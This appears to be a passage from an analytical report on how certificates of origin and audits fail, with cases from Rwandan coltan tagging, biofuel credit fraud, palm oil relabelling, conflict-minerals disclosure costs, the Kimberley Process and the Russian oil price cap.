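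Traxys, a Luxembourg trading company, bought almost all of African Panther Resources' coltan until ITSCI suspended African Panther in March 2025. Traxys began buying from Rani Mining in April and from Hillside Mining Company in May. Hillside had made its first shipment less than two months earlier, yet it was Rwanda's third-largest coltan exporter between March and September, with 108 tonnes. Traxys strongly denies that any of this coltan was Congolese. It says that the coltan's mineral composition differed from that of Congolese ore, that it traced the coltan to specific Rwandan mines, and that it signed contracts with both new suppliers before the suspension. Traxys stopped buying Rwandan tantalum in May 2025. ITSCI lifted African Panther's suspension after three months and did not answer when Global Witness asked why.

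Sunrise Metal Company stopped exporting when ITSCI suspended it in April 2025. At the same time, Better Off Equipment & Solutions, which gives the same address as Sunrise in its corporate documents, began exporting to three of Sunrise's former customers. Neither company replied to Global Witness.

Better Off works with Better Mining, a rival tracing scheme. Philbert Trading Minerals joined the same scheme in November 2025, the month ITSCI suspended the company. Better Mining denies tagging conflict coltan and says Global Witness has not proved otherwise. However, it does not publish its members' names or the risks it finds, so outsiders have even less information to judge it by than they have for ITSCI. Competition between certifiers gave suspended exporters another scheme to join in this case, although it could also raise standards.

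### The checks that Rwanda turned down

The German geochemical fingerprint for coltan could also have tested the mine names on the tags. A natural resources expert involved in the matter told Global Witness that Rwanda has repeatedly refused to apply it and has questioned its reliability. Global Witness calls the method highly effective and precise. That is generous, given the geology the two countries share, but even an imperfect test could have guided inspections.

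Export paperwork already contained a cruder clue to the coltan's origin, because laboratories measure its tantalum grade before export. Global Witness saw one sample with a grade above 41 per cent, much higher than is typical of Rwandan coltan. The laboratory company said it was unable to comment.

The other check was a regional inquiry. *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (Varga, Zounmenou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Congo asked the International Conference on the Great Lakes Region, an organisation of central and east African governments, to look into the smuggling. Rwanda opposed a commission of inquiry in a letter to the Security Council and at a meeting of the region's mining ministers. The ministers went ahead, and the commission was set up in August 2025 with a mandate to examine supply chains in both countries since 2022. Varga and colleagues urged Rwanda to cooperate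 fully.

A Rwandan government spokesperson replied in Mining Weekly that Rwanda, unlike eastern Congo, runs "a regulated and formalized mining sector" with appropriate certification. The UN experts accuse the authorities of inflating production figures to hide the smuggling. The Rwanda Development Board declared an annual output of 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of 3T minerals, but the country's own statistics institute, geological studies and ITSCI's records all contradict that figure.

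### Fuel that was never made

Rubaya's ore is real, but a fraudster in fuel markets may not need any actual fuel, because the value is often in the credit that comes with it.

In the United States, refiners and importers must supply a quota of renewable fuel or buy credits. Each credit starts as a number that a fuel producer generates for a batch it says it has made. Rodney Hailey, who owned a Maryland company called Clean Green Fuel, sold more than 30 million of these credits to brokers and oil companies for over $9 million in 2009 and 2010. According to federal prosecutors, the company never produced any biodiesel and had no plant that could make it.

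When inspectors from the Environmental Protection Agency visited in July 2010, Hailey told them he collected waste oil from some 2,700 restaurants, but he had no production records. A jury convicted him of fraud, money laundering and Clean Air Act offences in 2012, and a judge sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. The oil companies that had used his credits had to replace them, although they had bought the credits on the open market from a registered producer.

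A more recent European case remains unproven. A company in the United Arab Emirates passed an audit and obtained an ISCC certificate as a producer of renewable diesel. Germany's biofuel regulator, the Federal Office for Agriculture and Food, later suspected that the producer did not exist. ISCC suspended the certificate, and the German authorities blocked the credits linked to the fuel but later unblocked them. Unblocking the credits let their holders use them but did not in itself establish that anybody had made the fuel.

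If the regulator's suspicion was right, the audit missed something easy to check. An auditor may struggle to tell used oil from fresh, but can see on a visit whether a plant has the reactors, storage tanks and hydrogen supply needed to treat oil with hydrogen. A dishonest firm can still stage a site for the inspector, as American prosecutors say happened with servers in the Super Micro chip-smuggling case.

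### Palm oil declared as waste

Palm oil mills discharge an oily wastewater called mill effluent. European biofuel rules count the oil skimmed from it as waste, so fuel made from that oil is worth more than fuel made from fresh palm oil. This gives exporters a reason to label fresh palm oil as effluent. Indonesia gave them a second reason in 2022, when it restricted and taxed exports of crude palm oil to keep cooking oil affordable at home, because the tightest of those rules did not apply to effluent and other residues.

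In February 2026 Indonesia's Attorney General's Office arrested eleven people, including company executives and officials from the customs service and industry ministry. Prosecutors allege that between 2022 and 2024 exporters declared crude palm oil as effluent or a similar residue, under a customs code meant for solid waste from oil processing, and paid officials to let it through. They estimate that the state lost up to 14.3 trillion rupiah (about $850 million). The allegations concern unpaid duties and evaded export limits, and do not establish how much of the oil later entered Europe as certified waste.

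By early 2025, Indonesia's trade ministry was pointing out that the country exported more effluent oil and other palm residues than crude palm oil, even though these residues are a small part of a mill's output.

Prosecutors in the Netherlands and Bosnia have also pursued biodiesel producers. In those cases the fuel existed, and the dispute is over what it was made from or where it came from. Processing destroys most of the chemical evidence, so investigators have to work backwards through invoices, delivery notes and tank records, looking for waste oil that was recorded but never supplied.

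### Where the false statements entered

| Kind of falsification | Case | False statement | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production that never existed | Clean Green Fuel, United States | "We made this biodiesel" | Conviction |
| Production that never existed | Renewable diesel from the United Arab Emirates | "Our plant made this fuel" | Regulator's suspicion |
| Real goods relabelled | Indonesian palm oil | "This is mill effluent" | Arrests; prosecutors' allegation |
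| Real goods relabelled | Dutch and Bosnian biodiesel | A false raw material or origin | Prosecutions |
| Genuine labels moved to other goods | Rubaya coltan | "This ore is from a Rwandan mine" | Findings by UN experts and Global Witness; several companies deny them |

The table has no row for bribery because bribery can get any of these statements accepted. The Indonesian prosecutors allege both relabelling and payments to the officials who should have caught it. In Rwanda, the smuggler who telephones for tags says officials cooperate, though he mentions no bribe.

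In these cases, the false statement entered the record at the start, when Hailey generated a credit, an exporter filled in a customs code or somebody closed a tag around a bag in Kigali. Honest brokers, carriers and refiners then passed it on. Nobody is alleged to have broken a seal or hacked a register. The Rubaya case differs slightly because the ore had already travelled for days and been taxed by rebels before it entered any official record. ITSCI's system starts tracking ore when it is tagged, so it doesn't record that earlier part of the journey.

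Doubts arose when someone compared the record with a quantity the fraudster did not control, such as the capacity of a mine, the number of restaurants that had actually sold their oil, or the small share of residue in a palm mill's output. Stronger serial numbers would not have helped. Comparing records with such quantities is easy for a whole country but much harder for one company, because figures for individual mines and suppliers are usually confidential. The national totals make it very likely that tagged Rwandan coltan included Congolese ore in 2024, but a smelter cannot use them to identify which bags to refuse.

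## What do audits cost, and what do they miss?

A buyer who cannot see the figures for individual mines and collectors can send suppliers a questionnaire or pay somebody to visit them. The fullest public record of what these checks cost, and how much they find, comes from Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make companies report on their use of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the Democratic Republic of Congo and its neighbours. The law does not ban buying these metals.

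### What section 1502 asks of a company

*Conflict Minerals* (2024) lays out the steps. It is the last of 18 reports on the subject by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A company that files reports with the SEC first determines whether any of the four metals is necessary to a product it makes or hires others to make. If so, it must conduct a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", which usually means asking its suppliers. If the answers give it reason to believe that the metal may have come from Congo or an adjoining country, and may not be scrap, it must investigate the source and chain of custody and file a longer report.

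The SEC's 2012 rule also required an independent audit of the longer report, after a grace period for companies that could not determine the origin of their metals. In April 2014 a federal appeals court held that forcing companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated their freedom of speech. SEC staff then advised that a company needs an audit only if it chooses to call its products conflict free. None of the 100 filings from 2023 that GAO sampled used that label, and only seven of that year's 1,017 filers submitted an audit.

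Even in the full audit, the auditor gave an opinion only on whether the company had designed its investigation according to a recognised framework and whether it had done what its report described. A company that followed a sound procedure and described it accurately could pass while buying tantalum from Rubaya.

SEC staff loosened the rule again in 2017 by saying they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left out the investigation. Companies must still inquire and file, according to a legal notice on Mondaq about the June 2026 deadline.

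### The forecast and the bill

When the SEC proposed the rule, it estimated that companies would pay outside professionals about $71 million a year. Industry groups and consultants submitted their own estimates, which the SEC set out in the Federal Register (2012) before settling on a final estimate of its own.

| Estimate | First-year cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claigan Environmental, a consultancy | $388 million | About 6,000 listed companies |
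| SEC's final forecast | $3–4 billion | Its analysis of the comments it received |
| Tulane University's forecast | $7.9 billion | 5,994 listed companies and some 860,000 suppliers |
| National Association of Manufacturers | $8–16 billion | 5,994 listed companies |
| Tulane University's later survey | $710 million | About 1,300 companies that filed in 2014 |

The estimates differed so much because they rested on guesses about ordinary office costs. The manufacturers assumed that every company would need a new $1 million computer system, which accounted for $6 billion of their lower figure. Claigan asked a software vendor, whose most expensive package for the purpose cost $40,000. According to GAO, the SEC also expected companies to pay between $207 million and $609 million in each year after the first.

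The Tulane survey put average spending at $545,962 per company. Companies with revenue under $100 million averaged $190,333, according to MSCI's *SEC's Conflict Minerals Rule Cost $709.7 Million* (2014), a note from a metals trade association. These figures are also rough, because only 112 companies answered and Tulane extrapolated from them to the rest.

Much of the gap between forecast and outcome arises because the SEC expected the rule to affect 5,994 companies, but only 1,321 filed in the first year. The forecast of $3–4 billion works out to between $500,000 and $670,000 for each of the 5,994 companies, and the survey's average falls within that range. The match may be luck, because some of the models the SEC relied on also counted private suppliers' costs, which the survey left out. Schwartz and Nelson (2019), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Conflict Minerals Rule*, call the SEC's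 estimate baseless because the models behind it were unsound, a criticism that applies even if the average was roughly correct.

The Race to the Bottom, a corporate-law blog, drew the opposite conclusion. Its *Cost of Compliance with SEC Conflict Minerals Rule High* argued that the SEC had come "quite close", but it compared the survey with the $71 million in the original proposal, a tenth of the survey's total. The National Law Review gives two further reasons why companies spent less than expected: the SEC dropped most of the audits, and it excluded chemical compounds of the metals, which took many products out of the rule's scope.

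The Race to the Bottom reports that companies spent about $421 million on their own staff's time, $150 million on outside help and $138 million on computer systems. They spent $650,000 on independent audits, less than one dollar in every thousand.

### Most filers still could not name a source

GAO estimates that 62 per cent of the companies that investigated their supply chains in 2023 still could not determine whether their minerals came from Congo or its neighbours. Another 33 per cent said their minerals may have come from there, and the rest gave no clear answer.

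GAO (2016) put the share of companies that could not tell at 67 per cent in 2015, and an earlier edition of GAO's *Conflict Minerals* put it at 53 per cent in 2022. Each year's estimate comes from a sample and can be off by around ten percentage points, so the share may not have changed. Companies have got better at the preliminary inquiry. In 2023, 63 per cent reached some conclusion at that stage, up from 49 per cent in 2015. About 15 per cent of those that investigated further could also say whether armed groups had profited from their minerals, compared with some 3 per cent in 2015. All of them said no armed group had.

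The questionnaires are one reason for the poor results. A manufacturer may have around 1,000 suppliers, many of them several steps away from the smelter. GAO estimates that 95 per cent of filers surveyed their suppliers, and that 42 per cent of those filers did not hear back from all of them. Some suppliers send one answer covering everything they sell, so a company that bought a single component receives a list of smelters that may have had nothing to do with that component.

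Smelter audits should help because smelters are a control point, and 79 per cent of filers used the aud
results. But smelters treat their sources as commercial secrets, so some audit programmes publish only a combined list of the countries that supply all their smelters. A manufacturer can then learn that its smelter passed without learning where the ore came from. It can honestly answer "undeterminable", which has also been the cheap answer since 2014.

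### Who pays the auditor?

Few prices have been published for auditing a single smelter or biofuel plant. The best-known figures for minerals come from the debate over the American rule, and most are assumptions. The Federal Register records $25,000 for the audit of a small company's report and $100,000 for a large one's. Electronics firms expected to pay between $10,000 and $100,000. Claigan thought $100,000 was too much even for a company with $1 billion in revenue. Such a company pays $2 million or more for its financial audit, and Claigan expected a minerals audit to cost 1 or 2 per cent of that. EHS Journal's *Dodd-Frank Conflict Minerals by the Numbers* reported that some service providers were talking of $300,000 to $400,000, though they had an interest in high fees.

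The manufacturers' association and Tulane's researchers also disagreed about the cost to small suppliers. The association assumed that 55,600 small firms would each have to pay $25,000 to satisfy their customers, or $1.4 billion in total. The researchers replied that the rule does not require private suppliers to obtain an audit. They were right, but a large customer can still demand one, and a fee that is trivial for a phone maker could use up a small workshop's profit for the year.

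In the biofuel trade, the plant or collector hires and pays its own auditor. ISCC writes the rules but leaves the audits to independent companies called certification bodies. At least 46 of them were issuing certificates for used cooking oil in October 2024, according to Transport & Environment. A plant can choose among them, and Transport & Environment warns that this competition can lower standards, since a strict auditor risks losing clients to a lenient one.

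Smelters join audit programmes voluntarily, mostly because manufacturers want them to. Some have left, and industry representatives told GAO that these smelters see no need for an audit when the American rule does not apply to many of their direct customers.

### Below five tonnes a month

The cheapest way to handle small sources is to exempt them from audits, as ISCC does by accepting a signed declaration from any restaurant below its five-tonne threshold. Transport & Environment calculates that a kitchen would have to cook more than 50 tonnes of chips a month to reach that threshold, about as much as 18 fast-food restaurants cook.

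The threshold reflects the cost of visiting restaurants. On the same figures, an average fast-food restaurant produces a little over three tonnes of waste oil a year. If a collector paid $1,000 a tonne for it, a yearly $500 visit would cost about 15 per cent of the oil's value. Auditors are therefore meant to check a sample of each collector's restaurants, and how they do this matters more than the threshold.

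Transport & Environment looked at ISCC-certified collecting points in China, Malaysia and Indonesia, the three largest exporters of used cooking oil to Europe. Auditors had verified a sample of sources for only 9 per cent of them. For the other 91 per cent, ISCC accepted a phone call, an email or an online search confirming that some of the listed restaurants existed, so nobody had to visit one. These are percentages of collecting points, not tonnes, and if the audited collectors are the largest, they may handle much more than 9 per cent of the oil.

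A phone call can reveal that a restaurant on a collector's list doesn't exist. It is much less useful when the collector lists a real restaurant but triples the quantity of used cooking oil, because the person who answers may not know how much the restaurant supplied in a given month.

Mine inspectors in Congo have fallen behind as well. Under the region's certification rules, a mine with the top rating needs an inspection every year. A Congolese official told GAO that inspectors visited only about two-thirds of the country's small-scale mines between 2017 and 2021. Many of these mines are remote and some are dangerous to reach, so even one visit is expensive.

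### Surprise visits in China

An announced audit also gives a dishonest plant time to prepare. ISCC tried unannounced audits in 2023, after a surge in biodiesel from China that was supposedly made from waste. ISCC had heard that up to half a million tonnes of extra fuel had caused European prices to collapse, according to *7 ISCC certificates withdrawn or suspended so far in biodiesel-mislabeling investigation* (Kotrba, 2023). Such fuel was attractive to fake because European rules let countries count the emissions savings from certain waste-based fuels twice.

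ISCC sent auditors to randomly selected plants making biodiesel and renewable diesel, and to companies that authorities and others had reported. By late July it had withdrawn or suspended seven certificates. It said these cases "did not conclusively indicate criminal behavior". Germany's biofuel regulator filed charges against some companies with the public prosecutor in Bonn.

It is hard to tell whether seven suspensions is a lot without knowing how many plants the auditors visited. Even with that number, the failure rate would be a poor guide to the whole industry, because some visits were random and others targeted. A suspension also doesn't prove that the oil was mislabelled, since ISCC can suspend a company for inadequate records alone. Still, the unannounced visits led ISCC to suspend at least seven certificates that ordinary annual audits had left in place.

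### How likely is a sample to find a false record?

Auditors who visit restaurants can visit only some of them. Suppose a collector holds thousands of declarations, and a share *f* of them is false. A declaration drawn at random is true with probability 1 − *f*. If the auditor draws *n* of them, the probability that all are true is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the probability that the sample contains at least one false declaration is

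1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 2 per cent of the declarations are false and the auditor draws 50, the result is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64 per cent.

That is the chance that the sample contains a false declaration, but the auditor may not recognise it. If the auditor recognises only a quarter of false declarations, each draw exposes one with probability 0.25 × 0.02, or 0.005. The chance of exposing at least one in 50 draws then falls to 1 − 0.995^50, or 22 per cent.

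| Declarations checked | Auditor recognises every false one | Auditor recognises a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% |
| 150 | 95% | 53% |
| 600 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

An auditor who recognises a quarter of the lies needs about four times as many checks to do as well as one who recognises them all. Cheap checks can therefore be worth paying for in large numbers, but only against lies that they can sometimes reveal. If an auditor can never detect an inflated quantity by phone, making 600 calls instead of ten will not help to find one.

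A 22 per cent chance of exposure might still deter a collector if the penalty is large enough. If a collector caught cheating keeps the profit but pays a fine, the fine has to exceed about four and a half times the profit before cheating loses money on average. Losing a certificate for a few months may cost much less than that.

The formula also overstates how well audits work. It assumes a random sample, but a collector who chooses which files to show can withhold the false ones. And if 2 per cent of declarations are false, a random sample of 50 will contain only one on average, which the collector can explain away as a clerical error.

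### An experiment with 473 factories

The calculation also assumes that an auditor who recognises a lie will report it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must have an auditor measure their emissions in three seasons each year. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Gujarat already had several conventional safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

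Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were not working. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile mill cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly divided 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat into two nearly equal groups. One group kept the old system for two years. In the other, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced, usually within two weeks, to repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the readings. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy, paying 52,500 rupees to the auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' and 35,000 to the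 least accurate.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured factories under the old system without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of those factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit.

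Under the new system the figure was about 5 per cent, a fall of roughly 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the fall. Auditors in the new system still shaded some results. They placed 39 per cent of their soot and dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent for the engineers.

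Factories under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories). Most of the cuts came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so these factories had the most to fear from an accurate report.

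The experiment by Duflo and colleagues is the best evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who hires them, and officials accrediting auditors for exported AI chips could borrow its design. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects or show which part to borrow. They argue that the parts need one another, because higher pay without re-checks would leave room for bribes, and re-checks alone would do little if factories could still look for a lenient auditor. They also have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further.

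Gujarat's regulator was also unusually willing to act on bad audit results. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the sample. An honest audit gives a firm much less reason to change if nobody punishes the firm for a bad result.

Certificates of origin are also hard to check a second time. Ten days after a restaurant's waste oil is collected, it is in a tank with oil from other suppliers, and a second auditor can do little more than ask the restaurant for its receipts. An engineer checking a chimney's emissions can return after ten days and measure the same pollutants in the same way.

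## How well have origin rules been enforced, and have they reduced harm?

A trader who relabels goods will lose money on average only if

*p* × *L* > *G*,

where *G* is the gain from the fraud, *p* is the chance of being caught, and *L* is everything the trader loses when caught. If a fraud is worth €3 million and the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the loss has to exceed €30 million. Confiscated profit counts towards that sum, so a court that takes back the €3 million must still impose more than €27 million in other losses.

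Deterrence also depends on the authorities punishing the frauds they detect. If they punish only half, the loss needed to deter fraud doubles to €60 million. A shell company may not have €60 million, or any assets at all, which is one reason to punish individuals as well. Rodney Hailey's prison sentence probably worried other biofuel fraudsters more than any fine on his company, Clean Green Fuel, would have.

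The condition must also hold for each participant separately. A rule deters nobody if the seller keeps the profit and the penalty falls on a carrier who didn't know about the fraud.

### The Kimberley Process and its vetoes

The Kimberley Process can impose a very large loss on a country by suspending it from the legal diamond trade. But suspension requires consensus, and the definition of conflict diamonds covers only diamonds used by rebels and their allies. According to IPIS, the scheme has officially applied this label in only two situations, Côte d'Ivoire in the 2000s and the Central African Republic from 2013 to 2024. Even then, participants intercepted only a handful of shipments, and hundreds of thousands of carats from the two countries reached the world market.

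The Kimberley Process, the diamond certification scheme, faced its hardest test at Marange, a diamond field in eastern Zimbabwe. In late 2008 the Zimbabwean army drove thousands of small-scale diggers off the field, and Human Rights Watch reported that soldiers killed more than 200 people. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that fund rebels, so the definition did not cover diamonds tied to abuses by a government army. Participants stopped exports from Marange in 2009, citing smuggling and weak controls, then argued for two years before agreeing in November 2011 to let them resume. Global Witness, which had helped establish the scheme, left a month later, also citing its failures over Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela.

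In November 2025 Kimberley Process participants nearly agreed on a wider definition of conflict diamonds. The text considered at their Dubai meeting would have covered militias, mercenaries, criminal networks and private military companies. According to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025), 30 countries endorsed it, including every African government present. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine voted against the text because it left out violence by states. African producers refused to include state violence because they saw doing so as a threat to their sovereignty.

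Much of this quarrel was about Russia. The country mines about a third of the world's diamonds, according to EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service. The EU wanted participants to discuss how those diamonds pay for the war in Ukraine. Hans Merket, a researcher at IPIS, told JCK that the EU would never have accepted a new definition that still certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free. The EU had a principled case, but its veto also left mercenaries and criminal gangs outside the definition. The industry blamed a small minority for the failure. Jaff Bamenjo, who then coordinated the civil-society groups, disagreed and said that "vetoes came from all sides", according to Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Fails to Expand Conflict-Diamond Definition*.

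The Dubai meeting also failed to choose a chair for 2026. India eventually took the post, and the New Delhi meeting a year later adopted four decisions, all administrative. According to IANS, they covered the secretariat's funding, its budget for 2027, the choice of Armenia as chair for 2028, and a rule for when there is no vice-chair. Ronnie VanderLinden, president of the World Diamond Council, opened the meeting by asking for "a decision on two words". At the close he said he would ask Ghana, the next chair, to take up the definition, according to IDEX Online.

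### The case for the scheme

The fullest defence of the scheme comes from Ahmed bin Sulayem of the United Arab Emirates, who chaired it in 2025 and runs Dubai's commodities centre, which benefits from the diamond trade. In *Indispensable integrity*, he argues that critics fault the scheme for failing at a task it was never given. Its founders wanted to stop rebels from selling diamonds, and conflict diamonds have fallen from an estimated 4–15 per cent of the market to under 1 per cent. In his view, slow decisions are a necessary drawback of getting 86 countries to write the rules into national law, which no voluntary company programme can do. He also points out that traders who break the industry's warranty system risk expulsion from diamond exchanges.

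The argument about national law is the strongest of these. A customs officer in Antwerp can detain an uncertified parcel of diamonds, whereas a smelter that ignores a voluntary audit programme only loses some customers. The fall in market share is weaker evidence, because the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone both ended in 2002, the year before the scheme began, so much of the rebel trade would have disappeared anyway. The figure also depends on the definition of a conflict diamond, which excludes all diamonds from Marange and Russia.

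### Certificates for Russian diamonds

The G7's ban on Russian diamonds was supposed to fill part of this gap. The EU estimated that Russia earned about €4 billion a year from diamonds, including €1.5 billion from sales to the EU. The EU banned direct imports in January 2024. In March it extended the ban to Russian diamonds of at least one carat that were cut in other countries, and in September to those of at least half a carat.

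The EU built a fairly strict system for rough diamonds. Belgium handles 99.99 per cent of the EU's rough imports, so the Diamond Office in Antwerp serves as a control point where officials check the stones and issue a numbered G7 certificate. Since March 2025 the office has refused new parcels whose Kimberley certificate is marked only "mixed origin" instead of listing every country where the stones were mined. This helps, but the office still relies on the exporting government to compile the list honestly.

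Polished diamonds were also meant to have traceability certificates. The European Commission (2023) planned a blockchain ledger, a shared database that nobody can change unnoticed, using records from commercial tracing systems. The plan then changed repeatedly.

| Date | Requirement for polished diamonds |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Traceability certificates to be compulsory from September 2024 |
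| June 2024 | Start postponed to March 2025 |
| February 2025 | Start postponed to January 2026 |
| December 2025 | Commission says it will go on accepting ordinary documents after 1 January |
| April 2026 | A signed due-diligence statement replaces the certificate |

The European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025) attributes the last delay to "a lack of coherence" between countries' evidence requirements. The concern was reasonable, since dealers can send stones to whichever large market requires the least evidence. Importers must now be able to produce invoices, transport papers or laboratory reports if a national authority asks for them. A summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU Adopts 20th Package Against Russia & Parallel Sanctions on Belarus* (2026), describes the April change as "reinforced traceability evidence". That is generous, because importers now vouch for their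 own goods instead of providing an independent certificate.

Exemptions weaken the ban further. The EU has indefinitely postponed its ban on jewellery made in other countries with Russian diamonds. The EU and the United States also exempt stones that left Russia before the relevant stage of the ban took effect. *General License No. 104B* (2026), issued by the US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC), extends the American exemption to September 2027. The exemption is fair to dealers who bought their stock lawfully, but a smuggler can pass off a newly mined stone as exempt just by giving a false export date.

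### Oil below the price cap

The cap on the price of Russian oil depended even more heavily on signed statements. In December 2022 the G7, the EU and Australia barred their companies from insuring, financing or carrying Russian crude sold for more than $60 a barrel. They wanted the oil to keep flowing while Russia earned less from it. Most of the world's large marine insurers were in these countries, so insurance looked like a good way to enforce the cap.

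Traders who knew the price had to keep invoices or contracts. According to a guide by Finkelstein on the legal site JD Supra, banks and customs brokers had to ask for price documents where practicable, and otherwise for an attestation from the customer. Insurers and shipowners, who rarely see a price, could rely on attestations alone. OFAC promised not to penalise any American company that followed this procedure in good faith but broke the rules inadvertently.

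This "safe harbour" let honest companies stay in the trade. It also greatly reduced an insurer's expected loss from collecting a false attestation, provided the insurer didn't know it was false. Insurers therefore had an incentive to collect the attestation and ask little else. Lars Lange of the International Union of Marine Insurance said in 2023, "We are definitely not able to assess the oil prices of shipments". Lange added that he would receive an attestation while knowing that "something different is happening in the background", according to Insurance Journal's *Ship Insurers Warn of Russian Oil Price Cap Evasion* (2023).

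Price data soon supported Lange's view. Lloyd's List's *Shipowners and insurers rely on unscrutinised attestations* tracked 300 tankers at eight Russian export ports in September 2023. It found that 137 had given Western insurers documents indicating compliance, although the market price was about $22 a barrel above the limit. Some cargoes sell at a discount, so an average price can't prove that any one attestation was false, but it is hard to believe that all 137 tankers carried discounted oil.

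A medium-sized tanker carries about 700,000 barrels, so hiding $22 a barrel is worth roughly $15 million per voyage. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the loss from being caught would have to exceed $150 million to deter this. Britain proposed penalties that could exceed $1.2 million, according to Lloyd's List's *Russian oil price cap*. British law at the time allowed a fine of £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever was greater. Half the value of an $82-a-barrel cargo is about $29 million, less than a fifth of the loss needed. Most of the hidden $15 million also went to the seller, whom Britain usually could not fine.

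The United States imposed its first sanctions under the price cap on Russian oil in October 2023, on the owners of two tankers, *Yasa Golden Bosphorus* and *SCF Primorye*. Lloyd's List reported that companies incorporated in the United States ran the tankers' flag registries and that a London insurer covered *Yasa Golden Bosphorus*. The cargoes had therefore passed through companies that were supposed to use their paperwork to detect violations.

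In February 2024 the Price Cap Coalition tightened the rules. *Russian Sanctions*, a notice from the marine insurer West P&I, told shipowners to supply an attestation for every voyage within 30 days of loading. Companies with access to prices also had to itemise freight, insurance and other charges, because a seller could keep the stated oil price under the cap by inflating them. The coalition's *Oil Price Cap (OPC) Compliance and Enforcement Alert* still listed falsified attestations among the methods of evasion.

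The KSE Institute suggested a better fix, reported in Global Trade Review's *Prepare for price cap fraud as oil prices rise, maritime sector warned*. Only approved trading companies based in the G7 or EU could sign price attestations, so the signatory would have assets that a court could seize. A shipowner without a signed attestation would lose its insurance. KSE also wanted auditors to check the underlying transactions.

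Meanwhile, Russia found ships that didn't need attestations. Chatham House describes a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers, some with insurance certificates not backed by any solvent insurer. By October 2026, according to Wickenden, sanctioned shadow tankers carried 60 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil, and tankers owned or insured in coalition countries carried 37 per cent. Even if every attestation had been accurate, they would have covered little more than a third of the trade.

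Governments have tried to raise the cost of using these ships. By July 2026 the EU had listed 632 vessels and was adding 41 more, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Expands Shipping and Tanker Bans in 21st Russian Sanctions Package*. The number of tankers sailing under false flags, claiming registration in countries that had not registered them, fell from 112 to 40 in the year to the end of October 2026, according to Wickenden. But Russian-flagged tankers, which do not need false flags, now deliver 47 per cent of the shadow fleet's oil, up from 6 per cent.

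Britain lowered the cap to $47.60 in September 2025 and to $44.10 in 2026. Russia's revenue from seaborne crude still reached €352 million a day in October, the highest in records going back to January 2022, partly because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had pushed up oil prices. Wickenden estimates that a fully enforced cap of $30, with lower caps on refined products, would have cut Russia's seaborne oil revenue by a quarter that month.

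The EU has also prepared to replace the cap with a complete ban on maritime services for Russian oil, but has postponed the decision so that it can coordinate with the G7. Under a ban, an insurer would need to know only whether the oil was Russian, which is easier to check than its price.

### Section 1502 and the Treasury

The American disclosure rule on conflict minerals has had even less enforcement. A company that files a misleading report can be liable under securities law, but the SEC is not known to have penalised anyone for a false or missing report since filings began in 2014. If *p* is close to zero, the size of the penalty hardly matters. The number of companies filing had fallen by nearly a quarter by 2023. Some of the missing companies may have merged or changed their products, but others could reasonably have concluded that nobody was checking and stopped filing.

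Stricter enforcement would have improved companies' reports but might not have changed what they bought, because the law does not ban any purchases. The US Treasury can, however, sanction suppliers. In March 2026 it sanctioned the Rwandan army for supporting M23, the rebels who hold Rubaya, and it announced further sanctions over the conflict in April and June. It then sanctioned Gasabo Gold, a refinery in Kigali. The Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Rwandan Gold Refinery and Network Enabling Illicit Conflict Minerals Trade* alleges that in early 2026 Rwandan soldiers and M23 escorted at least 60 kilograms of gold, worth millions of dollars, from occupied parts of eastern Congo to the refinery, and that Gasabo's staff began refining it as soon as it arrived.

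Sanctions freeze a company's American assets and bar Americans from dealing with it. Foreign banks that help it also risk penalties, so a refinery can lose far more than the profit on 60 kilograms. The Treasury also sanctioned Gasabo's chairman, its general manager and three Rwandan mining companies. It sanctioned the mining companies because the chairman controls them, and did not separately allege that they had smuggled ore. Sanctioning companies for their ownership hurts their workers, but it makes it harder for an owner to evade sanctions by using a new company name.

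The Treasury also doesn't have to trace a particular bar of gold to a particular buyer or persuade a jury, which makes sanctions quicker than prosecution but gives the accused less protection. Officials also choose their targets with diplomacy in mind, in this case to support the peace accords that Congo and Rwanda signed in Washington in December 2025. Sanctions deter smugglers less if they might end with the negotiations.

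### Did violence fall?

How strictly an origin rule is enforced doesn't determine whether it reduces harm. Buyers may obey a weakly enforced rule because they fear bad publicity, and a strictly enforced one may hurt the people it was supposed to protect.

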